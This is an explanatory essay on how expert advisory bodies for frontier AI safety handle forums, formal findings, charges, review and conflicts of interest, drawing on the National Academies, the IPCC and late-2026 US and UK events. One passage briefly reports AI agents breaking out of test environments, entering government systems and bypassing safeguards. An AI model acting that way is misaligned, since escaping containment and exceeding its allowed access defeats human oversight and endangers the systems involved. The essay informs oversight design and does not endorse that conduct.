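# Expert advisory bodies on frontier AI safety: forums, formal findings and conflicts of interest

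## What expert advisory bodies do, and why independence is hard in frontier AI

An expert advisory body is a group of experts appointed to inform decisions that others make. Governments have long used such bodies for medicines, food and nuclear power, and now want them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies (the developers) build these models, and many of the people who know the models best work for the developers, own shares in them or receive funding from them. A body that excludes these people may not know enough, but the public may not trust one made up mostly of them.

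The US president has a standing council, PCAST, to advise him and recommend ways to strengthen American science and technology, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The European Commission consults a group on ethics in science and new technologies, which responds to requests or starts work on its own initiative. The group's secretariat then settles exactly what the Commission needs before drafting begins. The group's latest advice, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, dates from November 2026.

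The adviser discussed most often below is the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the US government and others. Congress chartered it during the Lincoln administration, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes its recent AI work, which includes 2025 reports on jobs and on biotechnology and a 2026 rapid consultation on cybersecurity.

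Advice from expert bodies is not binding. Benjamin Rosman chairs the independent panel that advises South Africa's government on its AI policy. In an interview carried by Head Topics as *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*, he said the government is free to ignore the panel. The minister is responsible for the policy. In return, the panel's members may dissent in public and criticise anything they saw from the inside.

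Advising, regulating, auditing and lobbying can all draw on the same knowledge, but they differ in how much power the expert has over the outcome and whom the expert works for. Suppose a town council must decide whether to keep an old footbridge open. The firm that built the bridge still maintains it and employs most of the engineers who have been underneath it. If the council asks six engineers for their opinions and then decides for itself, the engineers are advising. An inspector with the legal power to close the bridge is regulating. An auditor compares the firm's maintenance log with the standard the firm is supposed to meet and reports any gaps. The firm's director, who takes councillors to lunch to argue that the bridge should stay open, is lobbying.

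### The basic terms

The council can use its engineers in two ways. One is in a forum, a body that brings people together to discuss a subject but issues no findings or recommendations of its own. For example, the council could invite everyone who knows the bridge, including the firm's own staff, to discuss its rust at the town hall. The councillors would learn from the discussion, but nobody would vote on anything.

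Or the council can appoint six people to answer a set question with findings, conclusions or recommendations. This group is a findings committee, and the written question is its charge, or statement of task. "Can the bridge safely carry its present foot traffic for another ten years?" is a charge. So is "How should the council repair the bridge?", but that wording already rules out demolition. Whoever writes the charge therefore has considerable influence over the committee before its members begin their discussions.

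On October 15, 2026, a new White House task force on AI agreed to commission a report from PCAST. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas of risk the report is to evaluate: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. The list does not include jobs or privacy, though the public may worry about both.

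A consensus finding is a statement that the six engineers jointly adopt under a procedure they set out beforehand, for example that the bridge is safe for walkers but unsafe for maintenance trucks. The council would give it more weight than six separate opinions, which is why the firm would like to influence it.

The sponsor is whoever pays for the work, which could be the council or the firm. Disclosure means making a member's relevant interests known to the body or to the public. For example, an engineer might tell the council that she did paid work for the firm three years ago. Recusal means that a member withdraws from the part of the work in which she has a conflict, so the same engineer would leave the room when the committee discusses the welds she once certified. Disclosure alone is a much weaker remedy, because she still has her say on every question and readers of the finding have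 to work out for themselves how far to discount it.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is an interest or relationship that could compromise a member's judgement on the question, whether or not it does. The closest to a standard definition comes from a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies. It defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In the footbridge case, the primary interest is a correct answer about the bridge, and the secondary interest might be an engineer's shares in the firm.

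A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk of biased judgment. An engineer with shares in the firm under review has a conflict however scrupulous she is, because the finding could change the value of her shares. The Association of Health Care Journalists, in *Conflict of interest*, says that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. The National Academies, in their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021), add that finding a conflict "is not an assessment of the individual's actual behavior or character". Even so, experts tend to take the label as an insult, and critics tend to treat a disclosed tie as proof of a biased result.

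The most obvious conflicts of interest are financial, such as shares, a salary or a consulting fee. Institutional ties can also influence someone who gains nothing directly. An engineer may own no shares in a firm, for example, but the firm may pay for the test rig that her students depend on in her university laboratory. The 2009 report's list of secondary interests, which Columbia University reproduces in *Conflict of Interest*, includes professional advancement, personal recognition and favours to students and colleagues as well as financial gain.

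It is harder to say whether strong prior views are a conflict of interest. Suppose another engineer has written a newspaper column calling for the bridge to come down. She gains nothing either way, but the council can guess what she will say. The Association of Health Care Journalists counts an ideological interest as a possible source of conflict. The National Academies treat views separately from financial interests, and their policy does not bar people with strong views if they remain open to learning something that could change their minds. The committee may then need members with contrasting views. Candidates must still declare their public statements, including speeches, social media posts and journal articles, on the National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*.

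Treating views separately from financial interests seems right for frontier AI, where almost anyone who has studied the risks closely has a public position on how bad they are. Barring all of these people would leave a committee with almost no one who had studied the risks closely. A committee can also balance a member's view by seating someone who disagrees, but it can't remedy a member's shares in a firm by appointing a second member with shares in a competitor.

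### Independence from companies and from governments

The council also has a stake in the footbridge, because it would rather not pay for a new one before an election. If the council picks the engineers, writes their instructions and decides whether to publish their findings, the committee can be independent of the firm but still depend on the council.

The National Academies' policy limits on sponsors' staff also apply to government employees. A working scientist at a government laboratory often qualifies for a committee, while a senior official who makes policy does not.

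Government influence over expert advice is a current concern in AI. The US government has a small centre in the Commerce Department, known as CAISSI, that tests new models. It is not an advisory body, but officials rely on its expert judgement in much the same way. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, November 2026) cited two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. By then the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, which would give companies indirect influence through the government. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart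 gets.

That counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is also part of a government. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute had briefed him. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. So experts inside government can deliver unwelcome news. But it was Burnham who asked the institute to publish the letter, as 10 Downing Street recorded in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and another prime minister might have kept it private.

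### Why outside advice is in demand in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, many politicians stopped seeing the risks of frontier AI as hypothetical. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons, concluded that such incidents had damaged public trust. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, said that AI development needs to slow down and promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by their boards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six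 AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), critics suspected the developers of trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. The task force that Trump created in October is looking at ways for the government to verify the companies' safety claims independently, its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in an interview that MeriTalk reported in *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

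### The dilemma: knowledge or trust

Independent experts on frontier AI are hard to find. Hatheway (2026) wrote in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Those are a commentator's figures and deserve some caution, but people with long government experience give the same general picture. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and at the US standards institute, write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource of all, and that expertise has increasingly moved into private firms.

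Academics can have ties to AI developers too. Hatheway notes that they often need partnerships with companies to get enough computing power for their research. A rule that excluded everyone with a tie to a developer would therefore exclude many professors as well as the developers' staff.

Even a committee whose members have no conflicts of interest needs access to evidence that developers control. Developers hold unreleased models, which may be the most worrying ones, and the results of their own tests on them. Nguyen and colleagues describe outsiders getting access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and one release at a time. The Commons committee listed the lack of legal powers to obtain access among the gaps in British regulation. When Burnham wanted to know how fast AI was advancing, he had a letter from his own institute, but he also pressed the heads of Anthropic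 and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research.

So strict exclusion can deprive a committee of the facts it was set up to assess. But loose inclusion can lead to allegations of conflict or bias, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies, warns in the *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that these may undermine a report however competent the panel behind it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that the National Academies toughened their rules on financial conflicts after critics said that undisclosed corporate influences had tainted some of their reports. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the United Nations' AI panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A link to a company's funder is much weaker than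 a job at the company, but it still led to a damaging headline.

PCAST will soon face this problem of independence when it reports on model control and accountability, among other subjects. Its first 13 appointees, whom FedScoop listed in *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*, include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google cofounder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies all signed the September accord. Only one of the 13, the physicist John Martinis, is listed as a university professor. The council's membership does not tell us what the report will conclude, but it gives anyone who dislikes a reassuring conclusion grounds to object. It is also doubtful how much knowledge the council gains from appointing company leaders, because the people who know how a frontier model behaved in last month's tests are mostly the staff who ran them, and appointing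 a founder does not bring those staff onto the council.

A committee needs developers' knowledge while it is learning about the subject, but it puts trust at risk mainly when it decides what to write. It can therefore ask developers' staff to explain their systems, then give them no vote on the findings. This only partly solves the problem, because the staff still choose what to talk about.

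## How a forum works and what it may say

The National Academies run many forums, some of which are called roundtables. Their Food Forum is a good example because food companies and the agencies that regulate them have sat on it together for more than thirty years.

### Who convenes a forum, who pays and who gets a seat

According to *Food Forum*, the National Academies' booklet for the forum's thirtieth anniversary, the Food Forum dates from 1993, after a television report on chemical residues in food had drawn attention to public worries about food safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates much of what Americans eat, and a professional society of food technologists encouraged the National Academies to create a neutral place where company heads, officials, consumer groups and academics could talk openly. An outside convener was useful because neither the companies nor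 the FDA could have offered the other side neutral ground.

Organisations that take part in the forum also help pay for it. Sixteen of them funded its anniversary symposium in 2023, according to the National Academies' *The Food Forum 30th Anniversary* (2024): three federal agencies, eight food companies (including Coca-Cola, General Mills and Mars) and five societies and non-profit groups. Each of the sixteen had at least one person among the forum's 37 members that November. This is probably not a coincidence, whether or not funding formally brings a seat.

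The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* requires all of a project's sponsors to agree to any substantive change. Read literally, this would let Coca-Cola block a change of scope that the other fifteen sponsors wanted, and let the FDA block one that Coca-Cola wanted.

Most members who don't represent a sponsor are professors. In spring 2026, the National Academies' staff issued a public *Food Forum* call for experts, seeking nominations for about five of some 25 volunteer seats. Anyone could nominate themselves or someone else, but the staff make the choice.

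### From the agenda to the published record

A planning committee draws up the agenda for a public event. The committee for the anniversary symposium had nine members: three professors, three federal officials, a consultant, and one employee each from General Mills and Ocean Spray. The day was mostly panels, with three short talks and then half an hour of discussion. A former head of the FDA's food centre sat on the food safety panel with a vice president of Conagra, a large food manufacturer, and a professor from Purdue University. The committee member from Ocean Spray moderated the panel on food systems. The agenda included no time for a vote or for agreeing on conclusions.

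Afterwards the National Academies publish proceedings, a written account of what each participant said. The statements are the speakers' own, and the National Academies add that neither they, the planning committee nor the other participants endorse them. For example, in the proceedings of a roundtable workshop on AI and sustainability, the National Academies record that one speaker, Vaughan Turekian, noted AI's effects on energy and water use. That record is accurate if Turekian said this, whether or not he was right about the effects.

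Before publishing proceedings, the National Academies ask outside experts to check whether the draft reflects what happened, whether it attributes every view to a participant, and whether any statement might pass for a consensus. Reviewers of a consensus study, the formal report of a findings committee, instead look for evidence and argument behind each conclusion. A consensus study represents the position of the National Academies as an institution, while proceedings never do, even though the same press publishes both with the National Academies name on the cover.

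### What the forum gives up in exchange for its members

The National Academies' web page *Food Forum* says the forum's aim is "to illuminate issues, not to resolve them". The Academies bar the forum from giving advice or recommendations, and this rule makes its membership list tolerable. A Coca-Cola employee on a findings committee could soften a conclusion about sugar, but a forum doesn't issue conclusions. The Academies therefore exempt forums from the conflict-of-interest rule that governs findings committees.

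The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, has acted as if it accepts this trade. It helps fund the Food Forum and has sat in it alongside companies it often criticises. But it also published a report accusing the Academies of "serious breaches" of the rules on conflicts and balance when they chose members for study panels. These positions are consistent if the concern is whether people with conflicts write a panel's conclusions.

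A forum is of limited use to someone who needs an answer. An FDA official who hears six incompatible opinions about a food additive still has to decide which to believe, without the forum's help. She may understand the disagreement better than before. But the company's scientist probably knew the company's data better than anyone else in the room, and the official has no independent judgement of what he told her.

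### Standing committees

A standing committee can partly keep questions from ending with the discussion that raised them, because it follows a subject over time and can start other work on it. The remit of the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts* includes national security and the responsibilities of AI researchers. An undated description lists the committee as still in formation.

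The committee will choose its own topics and can discuss them itself or take them to a workshop organised by a separately appointed planning committee. Its work can also lead to a full consensus study or a rapid expert consultation, which is a short paper on a narrow question that gives its authors' views and makes no policy recommendations. For example, if members hear in discussion that developers' tests no longer predict much about how AI agents behave after release, they could hold a workshop to find out how widely experts share that worry. They could then propose a study with its own charge and committee.

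Such a study would still need money, because the National Academies want each project to have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. But a body that picks topics has more power than a forum that only discusses them. A member who works for a developer could steer the committee towards questions the developer finds comfortable without changing any finding. So it seems sensible to treat the choice of topics as a decision and to examine the interests of the people who make it.

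### Three AI bodies near the boundary

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body rather than a forum in the sense used here. Its members have included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI since 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Some of its work resembles a forum's, notably a March 2025 agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It also announces grants from an AI Safety Fund. But its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs up to July 2026, including *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* and *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Describing practices as "best", as the first of these does, amounts to recommending them. The body has also sent comments to US government agencies in its own name and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026.

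All this is legitimate work for an industry association, and developers may well know more than anyone about securing an AI agent. But the output should be treated as the view of a body that developers created. A technical report of August 2025, for example, covers how third parties should assess the developers' own models. An advisory body could use that report as evidence of what the industry considers workable, but not as an independent judgement of how much scrutiny is enough.

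It is harder to tell whose view AI Forge represents. AI Forge is a US research programme on AI for national security, run by the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) with CAISI, the government's testing centre. In January 2026 a workshop brought together eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) then set out 15 research challenges, such as tracing why an AI agent took a particular series of actions. The foreword credits the workshop's participants with "reaching consensus on these challenges", but does not name the companies or describe how the participants agreed.

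The three agencies gave guidance on the challenges, which the programme is to revisit every six months. The next stage is a forum of companies, universities and government that will "identify, fund, and manage" university research, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page. Marge's *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), a letter from DARPA's programme manager, gives project budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more. A separate organisation, Riverside Research, posts the calls for proposals and handles the first step of review, as GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains. Neither DARPA nor NSF names a steering body in its announcement. On the available evidence, the agencies steer the programme and the companies help choose the questions, but it is unclear who will make the final decision on which projects get money.

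Company influence over a research agenda can matter even though the agenda makes no findings about any company's product. DARPA tells companies that by joining they can help shape the "verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems, which would presumably include tools for checking their own products. The agenda also contains judgements. One challenge concerns models that keep learning from new data while in use, which an enemy could exploit by feeding them bad data. The challenge starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". This may be right for a military system under attack, but a findings committee would have had to defend that judgement.

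The International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the Safe AI Forum, are discussion meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that end in signed statements. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At the third meeting, in Venice in 2024, the group called for an international body to coordinate national safety authorities. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the group also wanted developers to show that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and wanted independent research funds that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

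These recommendations are not binding, though they may affect the reputations of the people who signed them. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the meeting, calls the result the first consensus between leading scientists of East and West on how to regulate AI. The consensus covers only those who attended, and scientists who accept an invitation to a dialogue on AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to think the dangers serious. Yet at one point the statement claims that "experts agree" about the arrival of advanced AI. Gardels also describes such scientists as disinterested, but the group includes a former company president. These limits don't make the recommendations wrong, but a government should read them as the considered opinion of some eminent people, produced without the set charge or outside review that a findings committee at the National Academies would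 have had.

### How the separation fails

Suppose an engineer tells the council's forum that the footbridge will last another ten years, and the minutes correctly record that he said so. A month later, a newspaper reports that the forum found the bridge safe for a decade. The newspaper has presented the engineer's opinion as a finding, though the forum never adopted it.

Readers can also mistake proceedings for the National Academies' own findings. The FDA cited the summary of a 2009 Food Forum workshop in its guidance to companies on whether a product involves nanotechnology. The citation may be proper, since a summary is a fair source for what a speaker said. But a company lawyer who sees the National Academies in a reference has to know that some of their publications carry the institution's authority and others carry only a speaker's. Reviewers can correct the wording of proceedings but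 can't control how others cite them.

The risk grows when a forum tries to sum up its work. Another of the Academies' bodies, a roundtable on science, technology and security, met 14 times from 2020 and then held a final workshop in July 2024 to draw the material together. Lynch (2024), in *National Academies Science, Technology and Security Roundtable*, recommended the recordings but reminded readers that the roundtable was a place for discussion, unlike the committees that write formal reports. Clear labels help, although they don't mean the same thing everywhere. The US National AI Advisory Committee, or NAIAC (2025), labels its documents as proceedings, findings or recommendations, and classes both proceedings and findings as "non-decisional".

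Members' employers can also shape the agenda. Two of the nine planners of the Food Forum's symposium worked for companies that paid for it. In a roundtable on genomics, the members themselves chose the topics, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Informing the Future* (2009). This doesn't prove that anyone slanted either programme, and officials and professors outnumbered company staff on the symposium committee. But outsiders can't tell, because proceedings record every remark on the topics the planners chose and nothing about the topics they dropped. In an AI forum, a dropped topic might be the one that most needs a formal study.

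Finally, an organiser can present attendance as endorsement. In his letter about AI Forge, Marge writes that the report was developed "in collaboration with" the eight companies. NSF writes that the programme convened companies and officials to "reach consensus", while the report's foreword describes the challenges as a synthesis of ideas from several sources, including the workshop. These descriptions do not show whether any company approved the final list. DARPA also treats nearly 130 responses to its request for information as validating an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. But universities had a reason to respond whether or not they agreed with the agency's priorities, because it was about to fund research.

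### Does discussion without findings do any good?

Defenders of forums reply that people can learn from a discussion even if nobody writes a conclusion. An official may find out which question to ask a company, or a professor may discover that a problem she works on has a practical use. This is plausible, and thirty years of meetings between regulators and food scientists probably taught some participants something, but there is little evidence of such learning.

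Most of the evidence of the forums' influence comes from their organisers. The Academies' anniversary booklet claims that the Food Forum's work has "touched countless lives" and lists its workshops alongside later government actions. A workshop on innovation in the food system took place a year before a presidential order on food supply chains, and one on alternative proteins took place a year before officials approved the first product made from cultivated animal cells. The timing doesn't show that either workshop made a difference. The FDA's use of the nanotechnology summary is the one link that an outsider can trace, but it also complicates the defence, because a record of discussion entered official guidance.

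Participants' own reports are a little more independent. Lynch, who attended one day of the security roundtable's final workshop, found it "extremely informative". Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards, with a larger effect, saying they influenced several nuclear treaties. He doesn't try to separate their influence from the other causes of those treaties, and Pugwash grew out of a public manifesto, so it was never purely a place to talk. The food companies and federal agencies have also kept paying for the Food Forum, which suggests that they benefit from it. For the companies, the benefit could be better science or simply regular time with their regulators.

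## How a committee reaches formal findings

An official who has heard six opinions in a forum and needs one answer has to ask for a findings committee. At the National Academies, such a committee usually carries out a consensus study, which follows much the same steps whatever the subject. Suppose the US government's AI testing centre asks the Academies whether the tests developers run before releasing an AI agent predict how it behaves after release. This example is invented, but the steps below are the ones the Academies use.

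### The charge and the members

The centre, as sponsor, works out the question, the duration and the cost with the Academies' staff and board members. A senior committee of the Academies must then approve the task, the work plan and the budget. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, this review often changes the proposed task, and occasionally the institution turns down a study because the question is badly framed. A question such as "How can developers improve their already reliable tests?" should not pass this review, because it assumes that the tests are reliable, when that is the question that matters.

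Once the charge and budget are final, the sponsor has no control over the conduct of the study, but it must agree to any substantive change to the question. If the committee discovers halfway through that the tests are fine but developers ignore the results, it needs the sponsor's agreement to study that instead.

Staff collect suggestions for members from many sources and propose a slate, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional committee. The public then has 20 calendar days to comment, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Anyone can point out that a nominee once consulted for a developer, or that no nominee has ever tested an AI agent. Staff who know a field well tend to know the same people in it, and public comment is a check on that. Members discuss the committee's balance and conflicts of interest at their first meeting,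 and the Academies give final approval only after looking into any objections. Members are unpaid and serve as individuals, so a professor doesn't speak for her university.

### Open evidence, closed deliberation

With few exceptions, the committee hears outside evidence in public. Developers' staff can explain their tests, and anyone can ask for copies of the written material that outsiders submit. If a developer submits a flattering summary of its results, a critic can read it and send a reply, which would not be possible if the developer briefed the committee in private.

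The committee then deliberates in private, without the sponsor or the developer's engineer who testified earlier. Privacy probably makes it easier for members to change their minds. But the public gets only a brief summary of each closed meeting, listing the topics and who was present, so it can't tell whether a member argued for softer wording.

### Review, sign-off and release

When every member is satisfied with the draft, the National Academies send it to outside experts. The committee receives their comments without names, so a junior researcher can criticise a draft by the most powerful people in her field. Under the Academies' guidelines, reviewers don't have to agree with the findings. They check that the draft covers the committee's whole charge and nothing beyond it, and that it makes clear what is uncertain and which conclusions are mainly value judgements.

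The committee must respond to the comments in writing but may reject them. One or two outside volunteers, called review monitors, decide whether the responses are adequate. Without a monitor, a committee could ignore a difficult reviewer, or a stubborn reviewer could delay a sound report. According to the National Academies, the monitor can suggest more revisions or recommend sign-off, and the Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. All the authors must also approve the revised draft. After that, only minor editorial corrections are allowed.

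The sponsor sees the report only at this stage. If the report concludes that the testing centre's own methods are as weak as the developers', the centre learns this too late to ask for a gentler conclusion. The National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies, says sponsors "are not given an opportunity to suggest changes". This is stricter than letting sponsors comment but not insist on changes. Under that looser rule, a committee's staff might treat a polite comment as an instruction, because they may hope for more work from the same sponsor.

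The review's weak point is its confidentiality. The Academies publish the reviewers' names but keep the comments and drafts confidential even after release, so outsiders can't tell whether the review removed an error or weakened an unwelcome finding. They also look especially closely at titles, summaries and recommendations about laws or budgets, the parts most readers see. There are good reasons for this, but it means that the institution has some part in writing the report.

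### What section 15 requires

Many of these steps have a legal basis. The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs groups that advise the president or federal agencies, including PCAST. The Act's definition excludes committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates (U.S. Code, 2024), but section 15, which Congress added in 1997, sets separate conditions for them.

Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency that commissions an Academy committee may use its advice only if no agency or federal official actually managed or controlled the committee and the Academy followed certain procedures. The Academy must publish the members' names and short biographies and give the public a chance to comment. It must make its best efforts to achieve a fair balance and avoid relevant conflicts of interest, and it must disclose any conflicts it can't avoid.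 It must also hold evidence sessions in public, summarise the closed meetings, and publish the final report and the names of the main reviewers.

These protections have gaps that matter for frontier AI. The Academy may close an evidence session or withhold material that falls under the exemptions in freedom-of-information law, which cover trade secrets and classified information. A developer's results from testing an unreleased model could be either, so the committee might have to rely on its most important evidence without letting critics see it.

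The section also applies only to committees created under an agreement with an agency. As worded, it does not cover a study paid for by a foundation or a developer, so the Academies would follow the same steps for such a study only as a matter of their own policy. The ban on outside control covers control by the federal government and does not mention companies, although the section does require the final report to reflect the Academy's independent judgement.

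### The IPCC: governments in the room

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). The authors form three working groups, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. They reach agreement by argument and don't vote. Outside experts review the first draft, then experts and governments review the second. The IPCC later publishes the review comments, which the Academies never do.

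The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary to express uncertainty in its findings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, and "very likely" means at least 90 percent. Its 2021 report on the physical science assessed how far the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C.

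They also reported high confidence in the lower end of that range, 2°C, but only medium confidence in the upper end, 5°C. Authors rate confidence separately from probability, by how much good evidence there is and how well the different kinds agree. For warming, the evidence includes temperature records, traces of ancient climates and the physics of clouds. The evidence against a figure below 2°C was stronger than the evidence against one above 5°C.

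The committee on AI agents would struggle to use the IPCC's likelihood terms. To call it "likely" that a test misses dangerous behaviour, it would need to know how often released agents have done things that their tests missed, and few such records exist. It could still use the confidence terms, as IPCC authors do when they can't put a number on something. An official would learn a good deal from "Current tests miss some dangerous behaviour (high confidence)" and "they miss most of it (low confidence)".

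After the authors finish, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors attend to check that each change is consistent with the underlying chapters, which governments accept as a whole without rewriting. The advantage of government approval is that a minister can't easily disown a summary that their delegation approved.

The disadvantage became clear in 2014, when Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, published an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* He complained that governments had cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The chapter itself was left intact, but ministers seldom read the chapters. The Academies' rule on sponsors exists to prevent this. An AI body that adopted line-by-line approval would give editing power to governments whose national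 champions build the models. This matters because the UN's new scientific panel on AI is partly inspired by the IPCC.

### Speed as a design problem

A traditional consensus study takes a little under three years, according to *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by people who worked on the Academies' advice during the COVID-19 pandemic. A study of AI agents that began now would therefore report in 2029, and its findings, even if correct, might concern tests that were no longer used.

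Much of the three years presumably goes to agreeing on the charge, finding the money, and getting a dozen busy volunteers to study the evidence and settle their differences. The safeguards seem to add little delay, since public comment takes only 20 days and the committee can work while the comments come in.

The pandemic forced the Academies to try a faster process. Their standing committee on new infectious diseases first met on March 11, 2020, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*. The first rapid expert consultation, on severe illness in young adults, came out three days later, according to a column by the National Academy of Engineering. Consultations from a sister network of social scientists took four to eight weeks.

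In June 2026 the Academies used this format for AI and cybersecurity. Bliss, England and Vigna (2026) wrote *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* as named authors and are responsible for its content. Bliss and Vigna work at universities. England is a consultant and former distinguished engineer at Microsoft Research, according to Galvin (2026) in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. The money came from a family fund that supports a standing programme for urgent questions, so the Academies didn't have to find a sponsor for this work. The programme aims to deliver advice in weeks to a few months, according to the National Academies' *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges*.

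Most of the time saved probably came from not needing broad agreement, since the three authors didn't have to negotiate with a dozen colleagues and their assignment ruled out formal findings, conclusions, recommendations and policy advice. Their work still went through outside review. The National Academies' acknowledgements list five reviewers and say that Susan Curry, who also helps chair the committee in charge of all the institution's reviews, oversaw the process. The reviewers did not see the final draft and were not asked to endorse it.

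The authors also took outside advice. One of the five people they thank for input works at Google, and the Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience discussed the subject at its spring meeting. The forum and the Google employee supplied knowledge, while others did the writing. A findings committee on frontier AI would need a similar division of labour, though this example was small and involved no formal findings.

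The paper predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the near term, because attackers can compress their work into fewer steps while defenders must coordinate across many systems. The summary, which the National Academies published with the paper, adds that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI systems can do in a cyberattack. According to the paper, restricting access to the best models may delay the spread of these capabilities but will not prevent it. In the longer run, AI could favour defenders if someone pays for the research and gives companies a reason to use it.

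These judgements are useful, and some look a lot like conclusions. One is that the baseline of cybersecurity across society "must rise". The Academies led their news release with that claim, and a busy reader could easily mistake it for a recommendation from the institution. Experts dispute the claim about restricting access, and developers care about it because it affects who may release which models. Three sensible authors provide weaker support for that claim than a balanced committee would.

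The Academies can also produce a full consensus report quickly. On August 7, 2025, they announced a review of the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger health (Guillén, 2025, *National Academies launches ‘fast-track’ climate review ahead of EPA rulemaking*). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had moved to revoke its own finding on the question and was taking public comments until September 22. The committee released its 137-page report on September 17 and found the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute" (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *US Science Panel Says Greenhouse Gas Dangers ‘Beyond Dispute’*).

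The Academies finished the study in six weeks partly because they paid for it from their own endowments and had no outside sponsor to negotiate with. But the American Institute of Physics reported complaints about possible bias among the committee members and about the use of private donors' money. RealClimate's *Lil’ NAS Express* (2025), written by climate scientists, describes the report as impressive despite the rush and credits the range of experts the Academies could call on.

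A more important reason, I think it is fair to say, is easy to miss.

 

The committee was updating an assessment from 2009 with decades of research behind it, so its members mostly had to check and summarise evidence they already knew. A committee on AI agents would have far less evidence to summarise. Rapid consensus seems feasible on narrow questions about AI where good evidence exists, but much less feasible on whether frontier AI is safe.

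### What the Academies have produced on AI

The 2025 reports on jobs and on biotechnology are the only consensus studies among the AI work in Kearney's overview. The overview also mentions the cybersecurity consultation and a group that the National Academy of Sciences convened in 2024 on the responsible use of AI in research. None of these covers frontier AI safety as a whole. Kearney lists only highlights, but would probably have included a study that broad.

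The National Academies' principles may make such a study hard to start. The Academies refuse work when there is too little evidence, and they avoid projects that would require value judgements. A study of whether frontier AI is safe enough would fail on both counts, since the evidence is insufficient and the committee would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A study of how well developers' tests predict the behaviour of released agents is more likely to be accepted. A sponsor who wants findings on frontier AI will probably have to ask for several narrow studies.

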